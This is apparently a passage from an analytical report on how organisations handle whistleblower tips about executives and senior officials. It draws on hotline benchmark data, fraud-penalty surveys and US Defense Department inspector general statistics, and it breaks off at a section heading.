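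Soltes found that 33 companies (13%) openly discourage anonymity in their codes of conduct, for example by stating that employees may remain anonymous but "are encouraged to identify" themselves. Such language was more common at companies that regulators had repeatedly penalised, with an estimated probability of 10% for a company with one recent violation and 17% for one with three. Companies with known problems may simply want to resolve reports quickly, which is easier when they know whom to ask. The language may still deter a witness from reporting a senior executive.

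Two-way messaging could ease this conflict. Hotline software typically gives an anonymous reporter a PIN and password, so an investigator can ask them questions without learning who they are. Four of the companies in Soltes's study had only an answering machine or answering service, which made such follow-up impossible. The software helps only if the reporter logs in again, which most anonymous reporters don't seem to do. A conversation by itself may not make the reporter much more credible. Their answers probably need to give the investigator something to check.

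### How corroboration changes the response

*Reject or Protect?* reports six studies of how people respond to complaints about workplace abuse, several of which test the effect of supporting evidence. In one, 493 adults recruited online listened to a complaint that another participant had been offensive during a group task. The researchers then told some listeners that a third member of the group had confirmed the story, and others that this person hadn't replied. The listeners rated the case's priority from one to five, knowing that a higher rating made sanctions more likely. Confirmation raised the average rating from about 3.6 to 4.2. In another experiment, the evidence was a chat log that had either survived or expired, and the average was about 4.3 with the log and 3.4 without it.

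The participants were ordinary adults judging a stranger's conduct in an online task, not compliance officers. The accused, User 1828, was the complainant's equal in every version, so the study did not test the effect of rank. However, the weak-evidence conditions resemble a case against a chief executive who controls the records and employs the other witnesses. If recipients give a tip lower priority when a witness stays silent, an executive whom everyone fears will benefit because fewer people report and because fewer witnesses confirm the reports that are made.

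A third experiment tested whether a good track record can take the place of evidence. Listeners gave an unconfirmed complaint an average priority of 3.95 when the complainant's two earlier reports had proved accurate, but only 3.17 when nobody had been able to verify her earlier reports. In the latter case, a confirmed complaint scored 3.95. Recipients normally can't see an anonymous reporter's track record, so supporting evidence should matter most for anonymous tips, and two-way messaging should help to the extent that it produces documents, dates or the names of other witnesses. The experiment didn't test this directly because its reporter was named.

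In the first two experiments, listeners also gave an unconfirmed complaint lower priority when it came from a woman than when the same complaint came from a man (3.49 compared with 3.76 in the first experiment). When the complaint was confirmed, there was no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to people relying on general beliefs when they lack clear information. Some recipients may well rely too on the belief that a successful chief executive is unlikely to be a crook, but these experiments did not test for this.

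Most real reports seem to arrive with little supporting evidence. In a pilot study, 70% of reports of abuse relied solely on verbal accounts. This is a problem for any company that wants corroboration before it investigates, because much of the purpose of an investigation is to find corroboration. An employee who overhears the chief executive tell a colleague to backdate a contract can't search the colleague's email, but an investigator can. A company that demanded proof at the start would screen out that tip even if it were true.

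### What happened after real reports of abuse

*Reject or Protect?* also uses a 2016 survey of US federal employees. Of the 6,879 who had seen or experienced abusive behaviour at work, 3,136 (46%) had reported it. The analysis covers the 2,469 reporters who gave usable answers, and 31% of them said the person they reported had faced corrective action.

This figure measures corrective action, not investigations. A careful investigation may find no grounds for action, and a manager can reprimand someone without investigating. The analysis also leaves out reporters who said they didn't know the answer, some of whom may have complained about people who received a private warning. Still, if most corrective action followed some kind of inquiry, the figure gives a rough lower bound for this group. Soltes's 90% reply rate is a rough upper bound for large companies, since a company that never answers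 a message is unlikely to have looked into it thoroughly. The true rate for ordinary reports could be almost anywhere between the two, and even combining them is risky because one comes from government offices and the other from listed companies.

The researchers checked whether the gap between women's and men's reports changed when the accused was the reporter's direct supervisor, and found no significant difference. That result doesn't show whether complaints about supervisors led to action less often than complaints about colleagues. A direct supervisor in a government office also ranks far below the top.

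### Whether artificial cases exaggerate inaction

Experiments could make recipients of tips look more passive than they are, because participants have little to lose by dismissing an invented complaint. A real compliance officer who ignores a report leaves a record that a prosecutor may later read, and may also have to face the person who filed it when they meet at work.

This objection is somewhat persuasive for ordinary reports. Soltes sent messages to working hotlines whose staff presumably thought the messages were real, and nine out of ten got an answer. The participants in *Reject or Protect?* also believed they were judging a real person, and on average they rated even unconfirmed complaints above the middle of the scale. Those ratings allow a fair comparison between conditions, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them, but they don't establish any absolute level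 of inaction.

For reports about executives, the bias more likely runs the other way, because the participants also had nothing to lose by acting. None of them worked for user 1828 or needed user 1828 to approve their bonus. An officer who opens an investigation into the chief executive may be risking a career, and an experiment that removes this risk will make recipients look more willing to investigate than they are. Soltes's field study is realistic but has the same limitation, since answering a question about a supervisor's invoices put nobody's job in danger.

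### The argument that executives get more scrutiny

Companies plausibly investigate tips about executives more often than other tips. Fraud by an executive costs much more than fraud by a junior employee, and a board that ignored a warning about it would look terrible. A complaint about the chief executive is also rare enough to stand out among hundreds of complaints about rude supervisors and missed overtime pay.

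A hotline tip led to the departure of the chief executive and finance chief of Chemours, a US company, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025). Investigations by the SEC and the Department of Justice followed, as did a class action by investors. The company said its internal review had found no material misstatement of its accounts, so senior executives can evidently lose their jobs after a tip even without a large accounting fraud.

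The Chemours case shows that a hotline can work against a chief executive, but we know about the tip because the company acted on it, so the case doesn't show that hotlines usually work. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, Soltes recounts that numerous hotline inquiries described how staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts, and officers took no steps to follow up. Large potential losses therefore don't guarantee an investigation, although these inquiries concerned a widespread practice rather than one accused executive.

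The argument's main weakness is that it treats the company as a single decision-maker. Ignoring a tip may be very dangerous for the company but safe for the person handling it. Suppose a compliance officer thinks there is a 10% chance that an ignored tip will surface later and get her fired, and a 30% chance that the chief executive will force her out if she pursues it. If she cares only about keeping her job, she will drop the tip, even if pursuing it could save shareholders a lot of money. An independent director who faces the same 10% risk from ignoring the tip, but only a 5% risk from pursuing it, would investigate. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two people is realistic because the chief executive usually has much more power over the officer's job than over the director's.

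An investigation could also embarrass directors if they chose the chief executive, approved the accounts in question or praised the strategy in public. That might make them eager to act before a scandal breaks, or reluctant to believe there is one. Hunton and Rose's experiment was meant to test how a threat to a director's reputation affects the decision to investigate, but the paper was retracted, so the effect is still unknown.

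A tip that gets more attention is also not necessarily more likely to be investigated. A complaint about a chief executive may reach the general counsel within an hour and take up weeks of meetings, while the lawyers demand stronger proof than they would for a complaint about a warehouse manager. The argument for greater scrutiny is therefore most convincing when a tip goes straight to independent directors.

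## How often investigated reports are substantiated, and whether executives are then punished

At the median organisation in NAVEX's 2025 data, investigators confirmed 44% of the allegations they ruled on, compared with 46% in 2024 and 41% in 2022. NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) puts the median between 41% and 45% for organisations in Europe, Asia Pacific, North America and South America. NAVEX sells hotline services, so it benefits if reports look worth having.

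Because NAVEX's formula leaves out cases that closed for insufficient information, the share of all investigations that confirmed anything is lower than 44%.

Substantiation rates vary widely between organisations. The middle half have rates between 28% and 62%, and the middle 80% have rates between 8% and 83%. Chance explains part of this variation, because some organisations decide very few cases. If an organisation with a long-run rate of 44% decided ten cases a year, it would substantiate between three and six of them in about four years out of five. But a range of 8% to 83% is too wide for chance alone. Organisations probably also receive different kinds of reports or apply different standards to them.

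### The typical organisation and the typical report

The median substantiation rate across organisations can differ greatly from the rate across all reports. Suppose three companies investigate 10, 100 and 10,000 reports, and substantiate 8, 50 and 2,000 of them. Their rates are 80%, 50% and 20%, so the median is 50%. But together they substantiate only 20% of reports (2,058 of 10,110), because the largest company handles nearly all of them.

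NAVEX's figures for the median organisation and for all reports combined differ most on anonymity. At the median organisation, 55% of reports are anonymous. Across all reports, the share is about 28%, which comes from weighting NAVEX's anonymous share for each type of allegation by how common that type is. Large organisations receive most of the reports, and a smaller proportion of theirs are anonymous.

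The same calculation for substantiation gives about 52%, compared with the median of 44%. The figure is approximate because the weights include reports that nobody ruled on. Still, it suggests that the average report is somewhat more likely to be substantiated than the median implies.

The rate across all reports can also change when the median organisation's rate does not. For accounting reports, the overall substantiation rate fell from 61% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the median organisation's rate stayed at 50%. A few large clients probably caused most of the fall, but a reader who saw only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that accounting tips had become much less reliable everywhere.

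### Whether the type of allegation can stand in for rank

NAVEX doesn't publish substantiation rates by the rank of the accused. One way around this is to look at the kinds of misconduct that executives tend to commit. The rates below are for all reports in 2025, except that the closure times are medians across organisations:

| Type of allegation | Anonymous | Substantiated | Median days to close |
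|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft of assets | 21% | 74% | 30 |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% | 26 |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% | 23 |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% | 31 |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% | 40 |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% | 30 |
| Conflicts of interest | 29% | 42% | 36 |
| Bribery and corruption | 41% | 40% | 68 |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% | 32 |

ACFE found false financial statements and corruption unusually often in executive departments. Investigators substantiated 46% of accounting reports and 40% of bribery reports, which might suggest that tips about executives are substantiated about as often as other tips.

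However, these categories are a poor stand-in for reports about executives, because they include reports about people of every rank. NAVEX's accounting category includes misstated expenses and misapplied accounting rules, which a junior bookkeeper could be responsible for. If executives were the accused in 5% of accounting reports, the overall substantiation rate of 46% would be compatible with any rate for executives. Everyone else's rate would have to be 48.4% if the executives' rate were 0%, or 43.2% if it were 100%, and both are plausible.

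The table is more useful for showing why comparing substantiation rates between ranks can mislead. Theft is easier to confirm than bribery, perhaps because investigators can count missing stock. If most tips about junior staff allege theft and most tips about executives allege corruption, executives will have a lower substantiation rate even if investigators treat everyone alike. A fair comparison would match tips by type of allegation. Stubben and Welch's records include a field for whether management was allegedly involved, which could help, although "management" might include shift supervisors.

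Closure times can help a board judge how its company handled a tip. The median case took 28 days to close in 2025, up from 21 the year before, but bribery cases took 68. If a company takes only a week to close an allegation that its chief executive paid bribes, the directors should ask what the investigator did in that time.

### Named and anonymous reports

The median organisation substantiates 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. This gap matters for reports about executives because people who accuse someone powerful have more reason to withhold their names.

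The mix of allegations seems to explain about five points of the 16-point gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports. Anonymous reports are common for discrimination and harassment, which investigators confirm less often, and rare for data privacy. If anonymity made no difference within any type of allegation, NAVEX's figures would still imply rates of about 54% for named reports and 49% for anonymous ones.

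The rest could come from weaker evidence or investigators' doubts. ASIS International's *Women's Workplace Abuse Complaints are Discounted More Than Men's, Researchers Find* quotes the *Reject or Protect?* researchers, who suggest that low corroboration may make people sceptical of anonymous reports. NAVEX's formula should exclude cases in which an investigator couldn't learn enough, but some investigators may still record those as unsubstantiated.

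Anonymity alone doesn't explain substantiation rates. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports are anonymous, compared with 50% of hotline calls, yet investigators substantiate 39% of web reports and only 33% of calls. Reports that arrive in other ways, mostly in person, have the highest substantiation rate, at 60%. This may be because the recipient can ask questions straight away, or because managers log a conversation only when they already think the concern is serious, in which case the 60% overstates how well the channel works.

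### Management decides what counts as substantiated

All these rates depend on verdicts that companies reach about themselves. In the survey by ACFE and The IIA, 84% of organisations had insiders involved in administering the hotline. Vendors record the outcome that the client enters and cannot independently verify it.

A substantiation rate of 44% therefore doesn't mean that 56% of allegations were false. If investigators never confirmed a false allegation but missed a third of the true ones, a 44% rate would mean that 66% of all allegations were true.

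A report can also count as substantiated when its most serious allegation is not confirmed, because NAVEX includes reports that prove partly correct. Suppose an employee alleges that the chief executive falsified revenue and that the finance team filed a report late. An investigator who confirms only the late filing could record the case as partly substantiated, which would raise the company's substantiation rate without any finding against the chief executive.

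When the accused is an executive, the audit committee usually oversees the investigation and may direct it, according to PwC's *Overseeing internal investigations* (2025). If a member of that committee has a conflict of interest, some boards form a special committee of other independent directors.

Having independent directors and outside lawyers investigate removes the worst conflict of interest, provided the tip reaches the directors. It also makes NAVEX's overall substantiation rate a weak guide to these cases, since that rate mostly reflects ordinary complaints. The directors might uncover things a compliance officer couldn't, but they might also demand stronger proof before making a finding that could end a chief executive's career and cut the share price. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

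### Why secondhand reports do better

In *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Stubben and Welch summarised a follow-up to their main study. The follow-up used more than two million reports from 2004 to 2017 and found that management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports, in which people pass on what they have heard, than firsthand ones.

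The 47.7% figure is a relative difference, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If management substantiated 40% of firsthand reports, a 47.7% higher probability would mean it substantiated 59% of secondhand ones. If the figure compares odds, as many statistical models do, the secondhand rate would be only about 50%. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) gives a larger effect for the same period, describing secondhand reports as "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated.

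One explanation is that secondhand reports are better. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) gives a broken thermostat as an example of a firsthand report and a colleague who may be embezzling as an example of a secondhand one. People rarely bother to pass on somebody else's petty grievance. But a petty complaint can still be true, and a broken thermostat is much easier to confirm than embezzlement. This explanation therefore works only if firsthand reporters also exaggerate more or misjudge what counts as misconduct.

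Another explanation is that managers are more willing to believe secondhand reports. In a series of experiments by Stubben, Burris and colleagues (*Not just hearsay and rumor*, 2024), managers suspected firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest, but assumed that secondhand reporters would pass on only legitimate concerns. If managers make the same assumptions in real investigations, the substantiation rate partly depends on which reporters they trust.

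Some evidence suggests that secondhand reports also contain better information. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that companies with more secondhand reports from employees had fewer lawsuits and lower settlements the following year, while firsthand reports showed no correlation with either. Managers' beliefs about a report can't easily explain later lawsuits and settlements. Both explanations are probably partly right.

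The result is mildly encouraging for tips about executives. People who see a chief executive's misconduct directly may have taken part in it, or may depend on the chief executive for their jobs. A finance manager who is too frightened to report it might confide in a colleague who isn't, and on this evidence the colleague's secondhand report has a decent chance of being substantiated. But the managers in this study were mostly judging ordinary complaints, and they might trust a rumour about their own boss much less.

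Welch and Stubben also found that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees send a vague message to see who responds, and tell the full story only once they trust that person. Companies that prioritize detailed reports may therefore overlook the most frightened witnesses.

### Whether active hotlines prevent trouble

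In their main study, Stubben and Welch examined which companies use their hotlines actively. They looked at the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often management reviewed them. They reported in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the more active companies tended to be older and more profitable, and to have fewer employees.

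They also found less hotline activity at companies with weaker governance, measured by an index of provisions that protect managers from shareholders. Activity was lower, too, at companies with more discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to change reported profits. Hotlines therefore seem to be less active where executives are harder to remove and where the accounts look more open to manipulation.

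The cause is unclear. Stubben and Welch suggest that companies that manipulate earnings may choose not to promote a hotline, or that hotlines may prevent manipulation. These patterns concern active hotline use in general, so they don't show what leads management to review a particular report.

The same study links active hotlines to fewer legal problems. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five in six others, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The published version also found fewer and smaller government fines at companies with more reports.

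These results are good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a bad sign. If more reports mainly reflected more misconduct, companies with more reports should face more lawsuits. The results are weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and treat its staff and customers better. A correlation therefore can't support Welch's statement in Security Magazine that a modest increase in reporting could save up to $8 million.

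The results for reports to regulators are also inconsistent. The earlier summary found no evidence that active hotlines affected how many people complained to regulators, but Welch's later article describes fewer such complaints.

Even if hotlines prevent lawsuits, they may not lead companies to act against executives. A company could avoid many lawsuits by fixing unsafe machinery and dismissing supervisors who harass people. Its managers want to know about those problems, but they may not want to hear reports of their own misconduct.

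Insiders warned management about serious problems at Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers, but their warnings didn't halt any of these companies' declines (Stubben and Welch, 2018). These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often warnings fail. But they do show that warning senior managers does little good when they are unwilling to act.

### What happens after a finding

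Often, nobody loses their job after a report is substantiated. In NAVEX's 2025 data, someone left the organisation after 28.8% of substantiated accounting reports and 41.9% of substantiated reports about misuse of assets. Multiplying these figures by the substantiation rates implies that someone left after about 13% of the accounting allegations that investigators ruled on, compared with 31% of those about misuse of assets.

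Organisations took no action on 10.9% of substantiated accounting reports. Across all types of allegation, the share of substantiated reports with no action was highest in Asia Pacific, at 24.5%. NAVEX doesn't split these outcomes by rank either.

ACFE does, although only for fraud. For its 2026 report, it asked examiners what the victim organisation did to the culprit:

| Outcome | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
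|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| No punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 23% | 30% | 36% |

The last row covers people who resigned, reached a settlement, received a suspension or a warning, or had already left.

Owners and executives were much more likely to escape punishment, making up about 16% of the culprits but more than half of those who went unpunished. Their frauds typically cost far more than employees' frauds, so this is surprising if penalties reflect the harm done. The examiners were reasonably sure who was responsible, so doubt about guilt is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

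Most owners and executives did face some consequence, however. Their dismissal rate was 16 percentage points lower than that of managers, because the share who received no punishment was 10 points higher and the share who received something short of dismissal was 6 points higher. The latter group could include a chief executive who resigned under pressure, which may be nearly as serious as being fired, or one who left with a generous settlement.

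### Whether ownership explains the gap

An obvious explanation is that nobody can fire an owner. ACFE groups owners and executives together, so its data can't test this directly, but we can calculate how many owners the group would have to include for this explanation to hold.

If some owners in this category could not be dismissed, and everyone else in it lost their jobs as often as managers did (68%), those owners would have to make up about 24% of the category to bring its dismissal rate down to 52%. If everyone else lost their jobs as often as ordinary employees did, the figure would be 31%.

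The same assumption can explain why 12% of the category went unpunished. If owners made up 24% of the category and everyone else went unpunished 2% of the time, as managers did, then a little under half of the owners would have to have gone unpunished. The other owners could have reached a settlement with their business partners, for example.

These numbers are plausible for a category that includes the owners of small firms. Ownership probably explains at least some of the gap and could explain all of it. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies dismiss a hired chief executive who commits fraud, and the true figure could easily be higher.

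NAVEX's data weakly support the idea that an organisation's size or ownership affects whether executives are punished. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees took no action on 35.9% of substantiated reports, while larger ones took no action on between 10% and 20%. But these figures cover reports about people of every rank, most of whom own no part of the organisation. Smaller organisations may take no action more often because they have less formal discipline or find it harder to replace people.

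Power could also protect executives who own no shares. A board may fear that dismissing the chief executive will alarm investors, or that the chief executive will reveal something embarrassing in court. ACFE's published figures can't separate the effect of power from that of ownership. A better test would include only executives of listed companies with widely spread shareholdings. Ownership would be a sufficient explanation if those companies dismissed executives as often as managers, but not if they still dismissed executives less often.

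The distinction between owners and hired executives also isn't always clear. A founder who sells most of a company's shares but keeps most of the votes can usually replace the directors, and so is about as hard to dismiss as an owner.

### Penalties outside the company

Courts and prosecutors could punish an executive whom the company spares, but they often depend on the company to bring them the case. Organisations in ACFE's 2026 report referred 54% of frauds to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition. About 72% of the referrals led to a conviction, so roughly 39% of all cases ended in one. Organisations filed a civil suit in 25% of cases.

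Among organisations that made no referral, 51% thought internal discipline was sufficient and 35% feared bad publicity. ACFE doesn't split these answers by the culprit's rank. Fear of publicity probably matters more when the culprit is the chief executive, since the story would be bigger news. But the losses are also larger, so an insurer or a major shareholder may insist on a referral.

Light penalties can also leave culprits free to offend again. About 14% of the people in ACFE's cases were known to have been dismissed or otherwise disciplined for fraud before. In roughly two thirds of those cases, the organisation they later defrauded had imposed at least some of that discipline.

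## What government inspectors' figures show about complaints against senior officials

Companies rarely publish what happens to tips about their own executives, but the US Department of Defense (DoD), which now calls itself the Department of War, has published similar information about its senior officials. Its inspector general's office investigates the department's staff and reports to Congress. For years the office counted complaints about senior officials separately, from receipt to finding. We can use these counts to calculate the investigation rate, the substantiation rate and the substantiated share of all complaints.

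Most of the figures come from Fine's *Senior Leader Misconduct* (2018), testimony to Congress by the official who then led the office. Under the department's rules, senior officials are current and former generals and admirals, officers selected for promotion to those ranks, presidential appointees, and members of the Senior Executive Service (the top tier of career civil servants) or its intelligence counterpart. In fiscal 2017, the department had 963 generals and admirals and 1,364 senior executives. This group is much wider than a chief executive and their direct reports.

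### From complaint to finding

Anyone can complain to the department's hotline. The military services must also tell the inspector general's office about any allegation they receive against a senior official. Its staff judge whether each complaint is credible and warrants an investigation, and they send possible crimes to criminal investigators. They generally handle the other cases against three- and four-star officers, presidential appointees and agency heads themselves. Cases against one- and two-star officers usually go to the inspector general of the accused's own service. The office reviews the final report in those cases and can send it back for more work.

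The accused learns of the allegations once the office has decided to investigate. Investigators take sworn, recorded interviews. If they plan to substantiate an allegation, they first let the accused comment on their preliminary findings. The final report goes to the accused's chain of command, which decides on any penalty.

The duty to pass on allegations makes them harder to suppress, because a service can't properly drop one without an outside office knowing. A company's compliance officer often has no such duty. But most of the investigators are less independent than this duty suggests. The inspector general's own office carried out only 84 of the 1,101 investigations completed between 2013 and 2017. Inspectors within the services, agencies and military commands did the other 92%.

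### Eleven years of complaints

The table combines Fine's figures for 2008 to 2017 with 2018 figures from Air Force Times' *DoD inspector general investigating fewer allegations of senior official misconduct* (2018). Fiscal years end on 30 September. The figures up to 2017 exclude accusations of retaliation, which the office counts separately.

| Fiscal year | Complaints received | Investigations closed | Cases substantiated | Investigation rate | Substantiation rate | Substantiated share of all complaints |
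|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 395 | 294 | 40 | 74% | 14% | 10.1% |
| 2009 | 451 | 402 | 47 | 89% | 12% | 10.4% |
| 2010 | 487 | 427 | 60 | 88% | 14% | 12.3% |
| 2011 | 616 | 338 | 63 | 55% | 19% | 10.2% |
| 2012 | 815 | 321 | 85 | 39% | 26% | 10.4% |
| 2013 | 703 | 271 | 80 | 39% | 30% | 11.4% |
| 2014 | 837 | 261 | 77 | 31% | 30% | 9.2% |
| 2015 | 711 | 242 | 64 | 34% | 26% | 9.0% |
| 2016 | 787 | 158 | 58 | 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
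| 2017 | 803 | 144 | 49 | 18% | 34% | 6.1% |
| 2018 | 785 | about 149 | 48 | 19% | 32% | 6.1% |

The investigation rate here is the number of investigations closed in a year divided by the number of complaints received that year. It is approximate because many of those investigations began with complaints from the year before.

The official counts also differ slightly. Fine gives 144 closed investigations for 2017 in one place and 161 in another. With 161, that year's investigation rate would be 20% and its substantiation rate 30%, but the substantiated share of all complaints would still be 6.1%. For 2014, Fine's two counts are 261 and 263, while a DoD Office of Inspector General review of delays gives 243. That review found that each investigating office had its own procedures and case-tracking system, which may explain the differences.

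Half-year figures vary more. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 410 complaints and 90 investigations for one April-to-September period, an investigation rate of 22%. The period must be in 2018, because the cases described in the article match those in the annual figures for that year.

### What tighter screening did

The inspector general's office attributes both the fall in investigations and the rise in the substantiation rate to a more thorough intake process. Air Force Times noted that the office did not explain how it decides which complaints warrant a full investigation.

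At first, the new process seems to have worked very well. Between 2008 and 2010, inspectors investigated 84% of complaints and substantiated 11% of all those they received. In 2012 and 2013 they investigated only 39% but still substantiated 11% of all complaints received. They had apparently stopped investigating many complaints that would not have been substantiated.

The later cuts seem to have done more harm. Between 2016 and 2018, inspectors investigated 19% of complaints and substantiated only 6.5% of all complaints, even though they substantiated more than twice the share of investigated complaints that they had a decade earlier.

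By a rough estimate, the office may have missed about 107 valid complaints from 2016 to 2018. This assumes that the 2,375 complaints from those years were as sound as those from 2008 to 2010. If so, inspectors would have substantiated about 262 of them by investigating as widely as before, but they actually substantiated 155. Their screening was still much better than chance. If they had picked 451 complaints at random, which is about how many investigations they closed, they would have substantiated about 59.

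That estimate depends on the assumption behind it, and findings may have fallen for other reasons. Officials may have behaved better. Fine describes ethics briefings for new generals and senior executives, and substantiated travel violations fell from 21 in 2013 to one in 2017. But inspectors may instead have stopped pursuing minor travel complaints. Half of the overall fall in substantiated allegations was in personal misconduct and ethical violations, which include sexual relationships with subordinates.

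Complaints may also have become weaker, perhaps because the department advertised its hotline widely, but the figures give little support for this. When complaints roughly doubled between 2008 and 2012, substantiated cases doubled too, so the additional complaints were about as sound as the earlier ones. The number of complaints has been fairly stable since then, so a later surge in weak ones is unlikely.

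Delays could have reduced the number of closed cases for a while. The average Army investigation took 168 days in 2013 and 453 in 2017. But in 2018 the inspector general reported that the average for senior officials had fallen from 455 days to 250, and the investigation rate hardly changed.

A shortage of investigators is more plausible as a lasting cause. Fine told Congress that inspectors had static or shrinking resources while their caseloads grew. Such an office might well drop complaints it would have investigated in an earlier year. The screening probably removed some valid complaints along with many groundless ones. Investigating a random sample of the dropped complaints would test this.

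### The most senior officials

A chief executive is more like the head of a military service than a one-star general, and the figures include very few people that senior. Of the 590 allegations that inspectors substantiated between 2013 and 2017, 24 were against three-star officers, four against presidential appointees and one against a four-star officer, which together make up 5% of the total. The rates in the table therefore mostly describe officials with several layers of bosses above them. The low number doesn't show that inspectors went easy on the most senior officials, because there are far fewer people at those ranks.

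The inspector general's own office handles most cases against the top ranks, so its investigations are a better guide to them. It completed 75 in the three years to 2015, but only three in 2016 and six in 2017. Fine explains that many of its investigators had been occupied by a single case, in which senior officials at US Central Command were accused of distorting intelligence to make the campaign against ISIS look more successful. About 30 staff spent 17 months on it, interviewing more than 100 witnesses and reviewing over a million electronic documents. A serious allegation against powerful people can evidently leave little capacity to investigate others.

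Penalties may also weaken with rank, even among senior officials. Excluding pending cases, the services took no action in 5 of 85 outcomes for one-star officers (6%), 8 of 84 for two-star officers (10%) and 4 of 20 for three-star officers (20%). The last figure rests on only four no-action outcomes, so the pattern could be chance. Ownership might explain the pattern in ACFE's fraud data, but it can't here, because officers don't own any part of the services.

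The usual penalty for senior officials of all ranks was mild. Excluding the pending cases and the 29 refusals to act, Fine lists 317 corrective actions. Of these, 73% were reprimands or counselling, and 16% were removals, demotions, resignations or retirements. Many of the offences were also minor. In 2018, for example, one Air Force major general received verbal counselling for having staff collect prescriptions, and a brigadier general received the same for selling a daughter's Girl Scout cookies at the office.

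These figures can exclude the most serious cases, because criminal investigators handle them. Robert Burke, a retired four-star admiral, received a six-year prison sentence in September 2025 for steering a contract to a company in exchange for a future job. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists his case under criminal investigations, separately from administrative investigations. Criminal cases count as substantiated in that report only if they end in a conviction and sentence, so their substantiation rate isn't comparable with the rate in the table.

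Inspectors can also examine the head of the department. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) evaluated the Secretary of Defense's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, and warned that sending sensitive information through it could endanger personnel and missions. The report's only recommendation was that Central Command's security office review how it marks classified information. A companion report recommended better training for senior officials. The office could publish an unwelcome finding about the Secretary, which is more than most compliance departments could do about their own top executive, but it could not impose a penalty.

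### Comparisons with junior staff

The department's statistics allow only partial comparisons between senior and junior people. According to Fine, the hotline received about 13,000 contacts a year from all sources and opened about 6,000 cases, or 46%. Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022) reports a similar result for a later half-year, when fewer than half of complaints led to a case.

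That 46% can't be compared directly with the 18% of complaints about senior officials that led to an investigation in 2017, because opening a case is an earlier step than completing an investigation. The hotline passes cases on to other offices, which may decide there is nothing to investigate. The denominators also differ, because some of the 13,000 contacts are from people whose problem has nothing to do with the department.

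In 2017 the department received 803 complaints about senior officials, or about 35 for every 100 generals, admirals and senior executives. NAVEX's median for organisations that track reports from every channel is 2.36 per 100 employees. The populations are very different, and one official may attract a dozen complaints, but a gap this large still shows that many people will complain about the powerful when they have an outside office to complain to. The figures don't show what fraction of witnesses came forward, because nobody knows how much misconduct they saw.

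Accusations of retaliation allow a more direct comparison. In fiscal 2025, the inspector general's office closed 26 investigations into whether someone had punished a whistleblower or restricted a service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general. It substantiated six, according to its April to September report and an earlier October to March report by the DoD Office of Inspector General. At least seven of the 26 were against a general, an admiral or a member of the Senior Executive Service, and it substantiated none of those seven.

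Two of the six substantiated cases were against a colonel and a Navy captain, who are one rank below generals and admirals. A third was against a contractor, and the other three arose in units that generals and admirals don't normally command. This suggests that none of the six was against the most senior people. If so, the office substantiated none of the seven cases against them and six of the 19 against everyone else. With so few cases, a gap like this would arise by chance roughly one time in eight.

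In Fine's older figures, the substantiation rate also varies widely by type of accusation. From 2013 to 2017, inspectors received 790 complaints that senior officials had retaliated against or restricted someone. They closed 234 investigations, equal to 30% of complaints, which is close to the 28% for other misconduct over the same years. They substantiated 15 cases, or 6% of investigations, compared with 30% for other misconduct. One likely reason is that retaliation is harder to prove, because an investigator has to establish why an official acted as well as what the official did.

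The services declined to act on three of the 17 substantiated allegations of retaliation, all three against Rear Admiral Brian Losey.

Complaints of this kind against people of all ranks rose by 78% over those five years, from 1,013 to 1,804, while those against senior officials rose by only 14%. Fine doesn't explain the difference. Junior supervisors may have retaliated more often, or their subordinates may have become more willing to complain.

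### Why recent figures are less useful

The two semiannual reports for fiscal 2025 don't allow the same calculation. Their sections on investigations give no total for complaints about senior officials, and the legal requirements they list don't include one. The law does require the office to describe each substantiated case against a senior employee, but an office could meet that requirement while dropping nearly every complaint it received.

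The headline totals are easy to misread because they combine different kinds of case. The office announced 16 completed administrative investigations for April to September 2025, but 13 were about retaliation or restriction. Only three were about other misconduct by senior officials, and the office substantiated none of them. In the previous six months it closed one such case and substantiated it. The year's total is therefore one substantiated case out of four, which is too few cases for a meaningful rate. This count also excludes investigations by the services, which made up most of the earlier totals. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) combines the same kinds of case in the latest headline figure, 15 investigations for October 2025 to March 2026.

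The one substantiated case from fiscal 2025 took nearly 32 months from complaint to published report. Two complaints about Robert Gold, a director in the department's research and engineering office, arrived on 7 March 2022. The DoD Office of Inspector General received them seven weeks later and published its report in late October 2024, after Gold had left the post. For comparison, the median organisation in NAVEX's data closes a case of any kind in 28 days.

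In 2021, the DoD Office of Inspector General received 981 complaints about senior officials and 1,680 about retaliation or restriction by people of any rank, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*. Inspectors in the services and agencies completed 199 investigations of all these kinds in the first half of the year, the office reported. Its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2021) lists another 152 in the second half, plus 15 by the central office. That makes about one investigation for every seven complaints. The rate for senior officials alone could be higher or lower, but nothing in these figures suggests a return to the rates of 2008.

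### Whether companies would do better or worse
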